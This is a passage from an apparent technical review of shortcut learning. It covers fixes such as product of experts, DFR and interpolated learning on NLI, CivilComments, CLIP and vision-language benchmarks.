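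They reasoned that a last layer trained on collapsed features would be biased towards the majority groups, because the average for waterbirds lies close to the waterbirds on water, which are by far the most common. They also argued that collapse happens only on training examples, so the features of held-out examples stay spread out, and a last layer fitted to them by gradient descent tends towards the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Earlier theory had linked that boundary to better worst-group accuracy in some settings.

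To test the first step, Hill and colleagues measured how widely the vectors spread within each label compared with how far apart the labels lie:

NC₁ = (1 / number of labels) × tr(Σ_within Σ_between⁺)

Here Σ_within and Σ_between are the covariance matrices within and between labels, ⁺ marks a generalised inverse, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The value goes to zero as the features collapse. Computing it exactly takes too much memory for large networks, so the researchers developed a way to estimate it from random samples.

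Neither step of the hypothesis held. Collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training on any of the four benchmarks, which included MultiNLI and CivilComments. The new last layer also approached the maximum-margin boundary extremely slowly, and margin size predicted each group's accuracy poorly.

The results fitted a simpler explanation, that last-layer retraining benefits from better group balance in the held-out data. It beat standard training only when the groups were better balanced there than in the training data, but then by a large margin. When Hill and colleagues controlled for the amount of data and its group balance, the worst-group accuracies of the two methods had a correlation above 0.9 on both Waterbirds and CivilComments. The method therefore appears to succeed for the same reason in an image task and a text task.

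On this account, balancing the labels can help without group labels because it also shifts the balance of the groups wherever one label is rare. In CelebA, it raises the share of blond men. In CivilComments, it raises the share of toxic comments without an identity mention from 4.7% of the validation data to 21%. It can't help on MultiNLI, where no label is rare, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' result on that dataset without group labels.

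*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), another variant that Hill and colleagues examined, balances the groups in a less obvious way. It leaves the held-out data as they are but gives each example a weight proportional to

β × exp(−γ p),

where p is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct label, β corrects for the frequency of that label, and γ is a setting to be tuned. In the two-cue example, suppose that the original network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 when bird and background match and 0.05 when they do not. With γ at 3.27, each mismatched picture gets 19 times the weight of a matched one, which is the multiplier that balanced the groups in the example for Just Train Twice.

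Like that method, AFR also assumes that a network's poor predictions point to the minority groups, which is doubtful for MultiNLI. But group labels for negation take almost no work to produce, since a search for four words can sort the whole dataset. Many spurious features in text are similarly easy to label once someone has identified them, whereas a person or another model usually has to label the background of a photograph.

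## Do fixes designed for language tasks work better on them?

Researchers who can detect a cue in text automatically can also build a shortcut model that predicts from that cue alone. *Product of experts*, the best-known fix to come out of natural language inference, trains the main model together with such a shortcut model. Three research groups published versions of it in August and September 2019.

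### How product of experts works

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a small model on the shortcut's features alone. For word overlap, these include the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They then freeze this model and train the main model, which reads both sentences in full, on the product of the two predictions. If the shortcut model gives label c the probability b_c and the main model gives it p_c, the combined probability is

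p_c × b_c / Σ_k (p_k × b_k).

Training lowers the loss of the combined prediction but changes only the main model. At test time the main model works alone.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "never", and the shortcut model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The untrained main model gives each label one third, so the combined prediction equals the shortcut model's. The table compares this with standard training. The "pull" is again the probability still given to wrong labels.

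| Correct label | Loss, standard training | Loss, product of experts | Pull, standard training | Pull, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1.10 | 0.105 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Entailment | 1.10 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The main model learns little from the contradiction because the shortcut model already predicts its label correctly. The entailment, an exception to the shortcut, now has nine and a half times as much influence on the main model's training.

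Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Let s be the shortcut feature and r everything else in the input, and assume that s and r are independent given the label. Then

P(c ∣ s, r) ∝ P(c ∣ r) × P(c ∣ s) / P(c).

The shortcut model supplies P(c ∣ s), which leaves the rest for the main model to learn. In the two-cue example, if a frozen background model contributes the background's weight of 2.94, the loss is lowest when the main model assigns a weight of 2.20 to the bird and zero to the background. Balancing the groups leads to the same rule, and the argument isn't specific to language.

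The method leaves out the division by P(c), so the main model also unlearns how common each label is. This makes no difference on MultiNLI, but on CivilComments it should act like class balancing.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, reach the same formula by adding the two models' scores, so that the main model fits whatever the shortcut model leaves unexplained. They also point out that if the shortcut model predicts every training example perfectly, the main model receives no gradient and learns nothing.

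In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) train both models at once. They also propose the *debiased focal loss*, adapted from a loss for object detection in images. It multiplies each example's ordinary loss by (1 − b)², where b is the probability that the shortcut model gives to the correct label. In the example above, the contradiction keeps 1% of its weight and the entailment keeps 90%.

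The independence assumption can fail. Clark and colleagues added a token to MultiNLI hypotheses that usually matched the label, and a second token that showed when the first was random. The main model learned to offset the shortcut model's bad predictions. Where the first token was random, it assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label that token indicated, when an unbiased model would assign 33%. On a test set where the first token was always random, its accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 63.2% for standard training and 78.9% for a model trained without the correlation.

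Their remedy, the *learned mixin*, has the main model learn how much weight to give the shortcut model on each example, and it reached 75.8%. But the main model can also learn to give the shortcut model no weight on any example and learn the shortcut itself. A further version discourages this with a penalty that has to be tuned.

### The gains on HANS

These are results for BERT-Base models trained on MultiNLI:

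| Study | Fix | HANS, standard training | HANS, with fix | MultiNLI, standard training | MultiNLI, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | product of experts | 62.4% | 67.9% | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Clark and colleagues | learned mixin | 62.4% | 64.0% | 84.2% | 84.3% |
| Clark and colleagues | reweighting by 1 − b | 62.4% | 69.2% | 84.2% | 83.5% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | product of experts | 61.9% | 66.3% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
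| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | debiased focal loss | 61.9% | 69.3% | 84.5% | 84.0% |

Product of experts gained four to six points with little loss of accuracy on MultiNLI. In both studies, however, reweighting, which gives less weight to examples the shortcut model gets right, worked better. Reweighting did worse than product of experts when Clark and colleagues planted a token that only ruled out one of the three labels. The shortcut model then gave most correct labels a probability of about 50%, so the weights barely differed, and reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for product of experts.

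He and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the HANS pairs that are not entailments. Using a shortcut model built on word overlap and a few other cues raised BERT's score from 7.8 to 70.9 on the lexical overlap part, from 0.4 to 41.2 on subsequences and from 11.9 to 61.0 on constituents. It also lowered MultiNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 81.7%.

Longer training may account for part of these gains. He and colleagues trained BERT for eight passes through the data with their method but four without it, and Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS keeps rising until about the tenth pass. Longer training could also explain why two studies got conflicting results with shortcut models given only the hypothesis, which cannot detect word overlap. He and colleagues still raised the lexical overlap score to 79.8, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that HANS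 accuracy fell from 61.9% to 60.4%.

This result suggests that the fix protects a model only against the cues that the shortcut model uses. Multiplying in the predictions of two shortcut models, one for the hypothesis and one for overlap, raised accuracy to 68.0% on HANS and from 77.6% to 78.6% on the MultiNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

The main model must also be able to learn the core feature. In Clark and colleagues' tests, a recurrent network without BERT's pre-training gained only three points on HANS, from 50.6% to 53.7%. One network tested by He and colleagues ignores word order, so it cannot tell who paid whom, no matter how training weights the examples.

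### Doing without a named shortcut

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) presents a method that doesn't require the shortcut to be described in advance. It relies on how quickly networks learn simple cues. In one test, 30% of the MultiNLI pairs were given a code for a label, which was sometimes the wrong label. BERT soon classified nearly every pair with a correct code correctly and nearly every pair with a misleading code incorrectly.

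Their shortcut model is therefore a second copy of BERT, trained for three passes on only 2,000 pairs. In ten such models, accuracy was 79% to 85% on pairs that a simple overlap classifier gets right, and 56% to 59% on those it gets wrong. The gap was similar for hypothesis-only cues. One copy failed to train, which was easy to spot.

Using this model in a product of experts raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 68.5%, slightly above the 67.9% reached with a shortcut model designed around word overlap. But MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, because a shortcut model that uses many cues reduces the weight of many examples. Utama and colleagues recovered about a third of the lost MultiNLI accuracy by gradually weakening the shortcut model during training, but this lowered HANS accuracy to 66.8%.

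The method also helped with duplicate questions, where Tu and colleagues had found that better pre-training did not help. On PAWS, the F1 score for pairs that differ in meaning rose from 17.6 to 69.4. Part of this gain comes from the model answering "not a duplicate" more often, since the score for true duplicates fell from 48.7 to 44.1 on PAWS and from 87.9 to 77.4 on ordinary Quora questions.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) uses a model with limited capacity instead of one trained on limited data, on the assumption that a small network learns mainly the shortcuts. Both designs resemble Learning from Failure, in which a deliberately biased network guides the training of a second one. Researchers in language and vision thus arrived at similar fixes, based on the assumption that a weak model's errors reveal the minority examples.

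### Editing the data by hand or by machine

Another fix from language research changes the data instead of the loss. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), had people make the smallest edit to each example that would change its label. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing the second sentence to "The doctor paid the actor" keeps the same words but changes the label. If the training set contains both versions of enough pairs, word overlap no longer predicts the label. The equivalent for Waterbirds would be to replace the bird and keep the background.

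In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022), Joshi and He studied why such data often help less than expected. They found that editors vary their changes too little, so a model trained on the edits learns the features that editors changed but may neglect others that matter just as much. The edits can also strengthen existing shortcuts. For example, if editors turned 10,000 MultiNLI entailments into contradictions by adding "no" or "never", contradictions would rise from 76% to 86% of the pairs that contain a negation word.

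Language models can now write the edits. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, finds two-word phrases that predict a label in SNLI and has a language model rewrite the premise so that the label flips. The same hypothesis then appears with two labels, which weakens hypothesis-only cues but not necessarily word-overlap cues. The language model's edits can also contain patterns of their own, so the problem that Joshi and He identified may remain. Ravuru and Srivastava cite that problem as a reason for using UNMASK's edited pairs only for tests.

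### Blending examples inside the network

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, blend examples inside the network, so nobody has to write new text. A small model called TinyBERT first classifies the training data, and the examples it gets wrong count as minority examples. Whenever the main model processes a majority example, the method picks a random minority example with the same label and mixes their internal representations:

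z = (1 − λ) × majority + λ × minority,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Suppose that one feature records the shortcut, at +1 in the majority example and −1 in the minority example, while the core feature is +1 in both. After mixing, the core feature is still +1, but the shortcut feature averages only 0.5. It varies from one mixture to the next, so it becomes a less reliable guide to the label.

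Korakakis and colleagues compared this fix with earlier ones on BERT-Base. The models tested on PAWS were trained on Quora questions. The last column gives accuracy on minority groups.

| Fix | HANS | PAWS | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.4% | 33.8% | 63.5% |
| Product of experts | 69.7% | 51.3% | 69.6% |
| Weak-model version of Sanh and colleagues | 71.8% | 53.2% | 67.9% |
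| Group DRO | 72.5% | 52.9% | 69.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.8% | 52.5% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 72.3% | 53.5% | 69.8% |
| Interpolated learning | 75.6% | 56.9% | 73.9% |

Product of experts did no better here than Group DRO, Just Train Twice or DFR, none of which was designed for language. It scored two to three points below them on HANS and matched them on CivilComments.

Interpolated learning came first on all three tests, three to four points ahead of the next best fix. It also beat standard training on HANS by 4.4 to 6.6 points in eight larger models, including GPT-2 and a T5 model with three billion parameters. It relies on TinyBERT's errors, so it shares the weakness of Just Train Twice on MultiNLI, where few errors are exceptions to a shortcut. This weakness may matter less for mixing than for heavy extra weights, because blending two examples with the same label seldom does much harm.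 The method would work on the features of an image network too, but Korakakis and colleagues tested it only on text.

### When the ranking reverses between two text tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava compared a similar range of fixes on cues that UNMASK found automatically. One variant, here called "weighted product", combines product of experts with extra weight for rare combinations of cue and label. SCER is Park and colleagues' embedding method. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

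| Fix | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | MultiNLI worst group, BERT | MultiNLI worst group, RoBERTa | CivilComments worst group, BERT | CivilComments worst group, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.4% | 74.5% | 62.1% | 71.3% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 71.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Weighted product | 65.0% | 78.6% | 73.2% | 77.0% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
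| SCER | 59.6% | 75.3% | 73.9% | 77.0% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| DFR, last layer only | no gain | no gain | 37.9% | 70.9% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| DFR groups, whole network | 56.8% | 76.7% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 70.1% | not run | not run |

The weighted product had the highest accuracy on HANS, gaining 12.6 points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa, but the lowest worst-group accuracy of any fix on CivilComments. DFR did best on CivilComments but did not help on HANS. The ranking of these two fixes reversed between the two tasks even though the models and the procedure for finding cues were the same.

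SCER did as well as the weighted product on the worst group of MultiNLI, where the cue is negation. That group has only 87 test pairs, so one more correct answer adds over a percentage point, and differences of a point or two mean little.

BERT's gain on HANS was large in large part because its baseline was low. Standard training gave 52.4% here, compared with about 62% in the studies by Clark, Karimi Mahabadi, Utama and Korakakis and their colleagues, so the best fix ended only about three points above their baselines. Ravuru and Srivastava used batches of 1,024 pairs for at most five passes, or about 1,900 updates, which may be too few for BERT to learn from the exceptions. The results also varied widely between runs. In three runs, BERT with product of experts correctly classified 37%, 51% and 75% of the non-entailments in the lexical overlap part of HANS.

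Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to how the shortcuts are distributed across labels. In NLI they are spread over three labels, whereas in CivilComments they are concentrated in the toxic class.

Another likely reason is that different corrections improve results on the two tests. On HANS, a model improves by relying less on the cue. In the CivilComments test, all 16 groups consist of comments that mention an identity, and the worst group under standard training was toxic comments that mention Christians. The identity cue points to the correct label in that group, so removing it does not help. Correcting for the rarity of toxic comments, as DFR does, helps. Product of experts should also do this to some extent, according to the derivation above, and it gained seven points for BERT.

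Another comparison supports this reading. When the shortcut model used only the ten words most associated with a label, all of them insults, product of experts reached 69.3% accuracy on the worst group. With UNMASK's cues, most of which concern identity, it reached 66.0%. Compared with simpler ways of finding cues, UNMASK's made the model more accurate on all eight groups of non-toxic comments and less accurate on all eight groups of toxic ones. Its average accuracy over the 16 groups was 77.6%, almost the same as the 77.7% for standard training, so the fix mostly moved errors between groups.

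Reducing a model's reliance on a cue does not guarantee better answers either. Ravuru and Srivastava measured how much BERT's predictions on NLI pairs changed when an edit removed a cue. DFR reduced this change by 62% and product of experts reduced it by 52%, but only product of experts improved accuracy on HANS. Some of DFR's reduction may be due to the model becoming less confident, since a less confident model's probabilities change less after any edit.

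### Effects on tasks outside the training data

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the NLI models, without further training, to sort news articles by topic. The model scores how strongly an article entails each topic and predicts the topic with the highest score. Just Train Twice raised accuracy on this task from 57.6% to 66.5% for RoBERTa but lowered it from 66.8% to 54.2% for BERT.

The gain for RoBERTa is large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of one to two points. The loss for BERT is much less certain, because its standard deviation was 15.8 points over only three runs. On HANS, Just Train Twice again had opposite effects on the two models, but this time BERT gained 5.8 points and RoBERTa lost 2.0. On sentiment, both models gained two to three points.

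Most of the other fixes slightly lowered accuracy on the new tasks. Product of experts lowered BERT's accuracy on news topics by 5.8 points, though this is also within the noise. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that removing NLI shortcuts disrupts surface patterns that are useful on other tasks. Just Train Twice could help one pre-trained model and harm another on the same text task, so a fix can fail to carry over for reasons other than the difference between images and text.

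### From text to questions about pictures

Clark and colleagues also tried product of experts on visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. Such models can often predict the answer from the question alone. They used VQA-CP, a standard dataset rearranged so that the common answers differ between training and test. For questions that begin "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The shortcut model received only the question's type, one of 65.

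| Fix | Accuracy on VQA-CP |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.2% |
| Reweighting by 1 − b | 40.1% |
| Product of experts | 39.9% |
| Learned mixin | 48.7% |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 52.1% |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 42.3% |

On VQA-CP, plain product of experts gained less than a point, while the learned mixin gained over nine. On HANS, product of experts gained more than five points and the learned mixin less than two. The learned mixin's advantage on VQA-CP makes sense, because the question type predicts some answers well and others poorly. The weight it gave the shortcut model on each question correlated strongly with that model's expected accuracy (0.77).

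The 52.1% is less secure than the 48.7%, because Clark and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty on the test set, as they acknowledge. Also, because the common answers change between training and test, any method can raise a model's score just by teaching it to avoid the answers that were common in training, whether or not it looks at the picture more carefully. The experiment with the two planted tokens showed that a product of experts can learn this avoidance. A score on questions with the original mix of answers would help to distinguish avoidance from closer attention to the picture, but Clark and colleagues report none for this task.

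VQA-CP is also only partial evidence that the fix carries over to images, because the shortcut is in the wording of the question, not the picture.

RUBi, a method developed for visual question answering, uses the shortcut model's predictions to scale the main model's scores up or down. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues applied it to text, it helped little. Its accuracy on HANS was 61.8%, against 61.9% for standard training. On a fact-checking test built so that the claim alone gives no clue to the answer, RUBi raised accuracy from 56.5% to 57.6%, while product of experts reached 66.3%.

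## Do models that take both images and text rely on the same shortcuts?

The shortcut in VQA-CP was in the wording of the question, but models that take both images and text can also rely on the scenery in a picture, as image classifiers do. A Waterbirds classifier learns this shortcut from pictures that researchers arranged, while an image-text model learns it from millions of pictures and captions, mostly from the web, and may never be trained on the task it is tested on.

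### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model from OpenAI, has an image encoder, which can be a ResNet or a ViT, and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector. Training takes a batch of images with their captions and raises the similarity of each image to its own caption relative to the other captions. For image i, the loss is

−ln [ exp(x_i·y_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i·y_j / τ) ],

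where x_i is the image's vector, y_j is the vector of caption j, and τ is a learned setting that controls how much small differences in similarity count. A second term does the same for each caption against all the images. Suppose a batch has four pairs, and a picture of a duck on a lake scores 5 with its own caption and 2 with each of the others, after division by τ. The model then gives the right caption a probability of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3e²) = 87%.

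To classify a picture, researchers write each label into a template such as "a photo of a landbird" and choose the label whose vector is most similar to the picture's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the model has had no training examples for the task.

The loss does not distinguish the duck from the lake. If the other three captions describe indoor scenes, recognising water is enough to pick out the caption about a duck. The two-cue arithmetic can therefore still apply, and the reliability of each cue depends on the web data.

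### Which image shortcuts CLIP has

An early test on Waterbirds comes from Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, tested two versions of the same model. These are the zero-shot results from both studies:

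| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, 2022 test | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50, 2023 test | 91.6% | 59.0% | 93.4% | 44.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP with a large ViT, 2023 test | 55.6% | 34.0% | 99.3% | 90.2% |
| CLIP trained by Ranasinghe and colleagues | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
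| CLIPpy | 76.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% | 80.0% |

Every model did worse when the background did not match the bird, so the Waterbirds failure occurs even without training on Waterbirds. But the background does not explain all of the low scores. The large ViT recognised little more than half of the waterbirds even on water, because it predicted "landbird" too often on both backgrounds. The labels may also lower the scores, since "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the backgrounds and a text encoder could match them to the scenery.

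Ranasinghe and colleagues modified CLIP to create CLIPpy. The usual ViT version of CLIP summarises the image in one extra token, which can mix bird and background. CLIPpy instead takes the largest value of each feature across all the patches, and its encoders start from other pre-trained networks. With CLIPpy, the background made a difference of only two to four points. Their ordinary CLIP started from random weights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the new summary from the effect of pre-training.

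CLIP does not share the blond-hair failure. Yang, Nushi and colleagues left CelebA out of their experiments because they found that CLIP's accuracy did not drop for blond men. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) support this finding in *SAGE*, where five CLIP-type models averaged 81.1% accuracy on CelebA and 75.3% on its worst group. That gap is about six points, compared with 54 for the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA itself.

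Some image shortcuts therefore persist in CLIP and others do not. A likely reason is that ducks are on water in most photographs, so web images contain that correlation too. Much of the tendency to label blond men as not blond came from frequencies specific to CelebA, such as its low share of blond people, and CLIP was not trained on those.

Yang, Nushi and colleagues found other cues that also reflect everyday life by running an object detector over ImageNet and comparing CLIP's accuracy on pictures of each class with and without each detected object. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP was over 60 points less accurate on babies' pacifiers when no baby was in the picture, and 45 points less accurate on can openers without a can. A person still has to judge whether each cue is spurious, because a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that it is. For example, CLIP might also do worse on taxis that aren't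 yellow, but yellow is arguably part of what a taxi looks like in some cities.

### Cues that people cannot see

CLIP's web-scale training data are hard to inspect, so it is difficult to trace a shortcut to a correlation in them. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Invisible Shortcuts* by changing the correlation themselves. They studied the faint traces that a camera and its software leave in the pixels. A linear classifier applied to an image encoder's features can often predict which make of camera took a picture, or how strongly the file was compressed.

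Such traces can predict content. Among about 40 million captioned web images that still carried camera data, pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each, with a weaker than usual, typical or stronger than usual association between topic and camera settings (Cramér's V of 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40). They trained a ResNet-50 on each set with CLIP's loss.

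The researchers gave each model a photograph from one type of camera, such as a smartphone, and had it find a matching subject photographed with another type. They measured how much accuracy depended on whether the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the first photograph. This dependence was greatest after training on the set with the strongest association, and generally smallest after training on the set with the weakest. In this experiment, the cause of the failure is clearly the same as in classifiers, because only the correlation in the pre-training data was deliberately varied.

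Stojnić and colleagues got the same result in an experiment with labelled images. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often its pictures used that setting. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, a ResNet-50 became more sensitive to compression. It also became better at detecting resizing and camera make, although neither had been tied to the classes. When the link was strong, the model was less accurate on ordinary test pictures.

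Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to these traces than networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. Ghosal and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet-21k made vision transformers more robust to backgrounds, so the same pre-training may weaken one shortcut and strengthen another. But the two collections differ in many ways besides their camera traces, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled ones.

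Part of this sensitivity can be removed after training. Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer to a frozen encoder and trained it against a classifier that predicted the compression setting from the layer's output. The method draws on a 2018 technique for removing biases from image networks. It made CLIP and several other encoders less sensitive to traces, including ones it had not targeted, and kept their accuracy at recognising objects. On altered versions of ImageNet, it helped the most sensitive encoders most but sometimes harmed less sensitive ones.

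### Models that answer questions about pictures

Newer systems connect an image encoder to a large language model, which answers questions about the image. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waterbirds and CelebA no longer challenge these models when the models are used without further training. Researchers therefore have to look for other cues that mislead them.

SpurLens does this automatically for one object at a time. GPT-4 proposes up to 32 cues, which are things that often appear near the object, and further questions filter out unsuitable ones, such as a screen when the object is a laptop. For each remaining cue, an object detector ranks real photographs by how clearly the cue is present. The tested model then answers three versions of a question about whether the object is in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs. Photographs with the object are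 used to measure recognition, and those without it are used to measure *hallucination*, which is reporting an object that is absent.

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models: Llama-3.2, LLaVA-1.6 and two versions of Qwen. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time with the strongest cue present and 67.6% without it. The cues also made it 26 times as likely to hallucinate, although such a ratio can be large when hallucinations are otherwise rare. Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported hydrants that weren't there seven times as often in street scenes as in unrelated pictures.

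SpurLens reports only the cue with the largest gap for each object, so the reported gaps are larger than a typical cue would produce. Objects in unusual places may also be smaller or harder to see, which could explain some of the gap. But Hosseini and colleagues found that the gaps exceeded a random baseline, and poor visibility cannot explain the hallucinations, because the object is absent from those images. The image encoder alone showed the same bias, so the bias does not arise only when the language model interprets the image.

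Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes instead of a list of objects. They built their test set, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious cue, and human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each one, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without.
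4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene.
5. The researchers kept a question if the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

This left 124 cues. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to describe sunny weather as rainy. The table shows some of the 15 models tested. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same sources.

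| Model | Original 124 questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

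All 15 models scored below chance on the original questions, but those questions were chosen from GPT-4o's errors and other models probably find many of them hard too, which makes the result less striking. The generated pictures are somewhat better evidence because each was made to have a clear answer. It would be fairest to compare them with the matching pictures without the cue, rather than with ordinary questions, which may be easier. Stronger models have since replaced those in the table, so we can learn little from these scores about the best current models.

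SpuriVerse also uses "spurious" more broadly than the classifier benchmarks do. In its largest category, 37% of the cues, a model answers about the most prominent thing in the picture instead of the one it was asked about. Another category covers lookalikes, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person. These errors need not come from a correlation in the training data. The 33% of cues that involve objects commonly seen together, such as ski poles and skiing, are more like the background cue in Waterbirds.

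### Warnings, and training on other cues

Yang, Lee and colleagues prompted the model to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the original questions and from 43% to 58% on the generated pictures. Selection explains part of the first gain, because almost any change of answer helps on questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. Hosseini and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they told models about the cues, though they asked only whether an object was present.

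Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained two models on some of the cues and tested them on the others:

| Training data | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5, unseen cues | Qwen2.5, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
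| Generated pictures plus ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on some cues thus helped a great deal with cues the models had not seen, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend to the whole scene, and that their accuracy on ordinary questions had depended on shortcuts.

The fine-tuned models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer. Every generated training picture is in effect a minority example, in which that answer is wrong, so a model could do well by avoiding it, much as too large a multiplier in Just Train Twice would teach the reverse shortcut. This would also lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which fits either explanation.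 Testing the fine-tuned models on pictures where the cue points to the correct answer would help to decide between the two.

### Classifier fixes applied to image-text models

Group DRO carries over to CLIP with little change. Yang, Nushi and colleagues kept both encoders frozen and trained only the layers that project their outputs into the shared space. These are the results on Waterbirds:

| Training | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, worst group | Large ViT, average | Large ViT, worst group |
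|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 90.8% | 44.9% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Standard training | 93.5% | 54.4% | 96.8% | 58.1% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
| CLIP's own loss | 81.3% | 77.1% | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| CLIP's loss with added terms | 84.7% | 77.5% | 97.1% | 89.7% |

The last row is the researchers' own method. It adds loss terms that push apart the representations of different labels, and of descriptions that differ in the spurious feature. The researchers report a gain of 23 points over standard training for the ResNet-50, but almost all of it comes from using CLIP's own loss on the bird labels. The added terms had a clearer effect on heat maps of the image regions behind each answer, making them overlap the bird much more. All the scores depend on group labels in the validation set, because the researchers used those labels to decide when to stop training.

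The high scores after Group DRO also show that the frozen encoders' features contained enough information to classify the birds. As with DFR, much of the problem was in how the model used those features.

A more recent fix, PURGE, comes from *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its most successful version sorts pictures by whether they contain an object and whether they contain a cue for it, the same four groups that SpurLens uses. It then trains only on the two groups where object and cue disagree. The model should keep answering "yes" when it sees a hydrant without a street, and stop answering "yes" when it sees a street without a hydrant. The groups come straight from classifier research, while the loss comes from *machine unlearning*, which tries to make a model forget specific things. For each picture to be forgotten,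 it adds a penalty proportional to

ln[ 1 + (p_new / p_old)^β ],

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the unwanted answer before and during training. The penalty fades as p_new approaches zero, so training does not keep pushing on an answer the model has already given up.

On held-out pictures from the researchers' own dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6, from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5. Some of the gain may come from training on the same kind of question. On Waterbirds, PURGE raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP with a ResNet-50 from 44.9% to 79.6%, with an average accuracy of 90.9%. Its worst-group accuracy is higher than the 73.7% for Group DRO, but the comparison figures are identical to those in the 2023 study, so the two methods were probably not trained under the same conditions.

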